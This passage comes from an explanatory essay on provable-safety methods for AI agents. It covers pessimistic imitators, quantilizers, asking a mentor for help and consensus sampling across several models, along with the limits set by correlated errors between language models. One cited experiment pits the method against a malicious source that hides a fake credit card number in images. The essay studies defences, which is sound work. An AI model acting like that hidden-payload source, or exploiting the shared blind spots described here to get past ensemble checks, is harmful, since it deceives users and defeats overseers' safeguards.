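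*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also seek reward. Its limit on the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows with time T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the limit on the average shortfall takes about four million times as long. These mentors also always take the same action in the same situation, which leaves a quantilizer nothing to select from.

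### Using several trained models

A more practical version trains a handful of models and assigns each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. The bound holds even if none of the models is exactly right, as long as each harmful action has at least one model that doesn't overestimate its probability. This can be a different model for each action.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an efficient method of this kind. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability of that answer under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections it abstains. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance of one among the s safest models. With s = 1, the method uses the lowest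 probability, as the pessimistic imitator does, but one malicious model can then make it abstain every time.

With more tries, the method asks for help less often and comes closer to rescaling. With R tries, it asks for help with probability (1 − Z)^R, and with unlimited tries it gives exactly the rescaled distribution. If s = 1 and Z = 0.01, a method with ten tries still asks for help 90% of the time, and an answer can become 9.6 times as likely as its lowest probability. With 100 tries, it asks for help 37% of the time, and an answer can become 63 times as likely as its lowest probability. A quantilizer can then raise the answer's probability by a further factor of up to 1/q.

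Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources and s = 2. Two sources were ordinary runs of one image generator, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in normal-looking pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a hidden number, whereas picking a source at random would return one a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one try and on none with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources agreed completely because they were the same model. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output.

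*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it always answers, by picking one of the rejected candidates if every try fails. In its experiments, this version was safer and more useful than the original. But the limit on risk gains an extra term: the chance that all R tries fail, (1 − Z)^R, times the chance that the forced answer is unsafe. That term is tiny when the models overlap a lot. But with Z = 0.01 and ten tries, the method forces an answer about 90% of the time, and those are the cases in which the models disagreed most.

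Taking the lowest probability can't correct an error that all the models share. If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions but five models all estimate the probability at one in 1,000, the lowest estimate is still one in 1,000, and the quantilizer is no safer than with one model. The agent would also rarely ask for help, because the models agree. If each model had an independent 10% chance of overestimating a harmful action this badly, all five would do so for only one such action in 100,000. But if a shared flaw makes every model overestimate one harmful action in 100, adding more models can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

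Language models share many of their errors. When Aher and colleagues asked for the melting point of aluminum, people simulated by three different models mostly gave the exact answer, so even the lowest of the three models' probabilities for that answer would be far above the human probability. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 37 models answer surveys as assigned personas. The models agreed with one another about as much as the median model agreed with people. If their errors were independent, two models should agree with each other less than that. Averaging the models' answers removed variation between respondents but apparently kept the shared error.

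Tests on factual and forecasting questions are less direct, since they compare models with the right answer rather than with human behavior, but they show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 after allowing for extreme values. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others, so mixing developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more agreement between related models, but also between more accurate ones, so the problem could grow as models improve.

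*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) comes closest to testing an agent that asks for help only when its models disagree. When four models from different families all gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on one set of math problems, but only 76.9% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 70.2% on the broader MMLU-Pro exam. On those last two tests, an agent relying on the models' agreement would have gone ahead with a wrong answer in roughly a quarter of the cases where all four agreed.

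Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step toward a usable pessimistic imitator. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers every relevant kind of plausible model.
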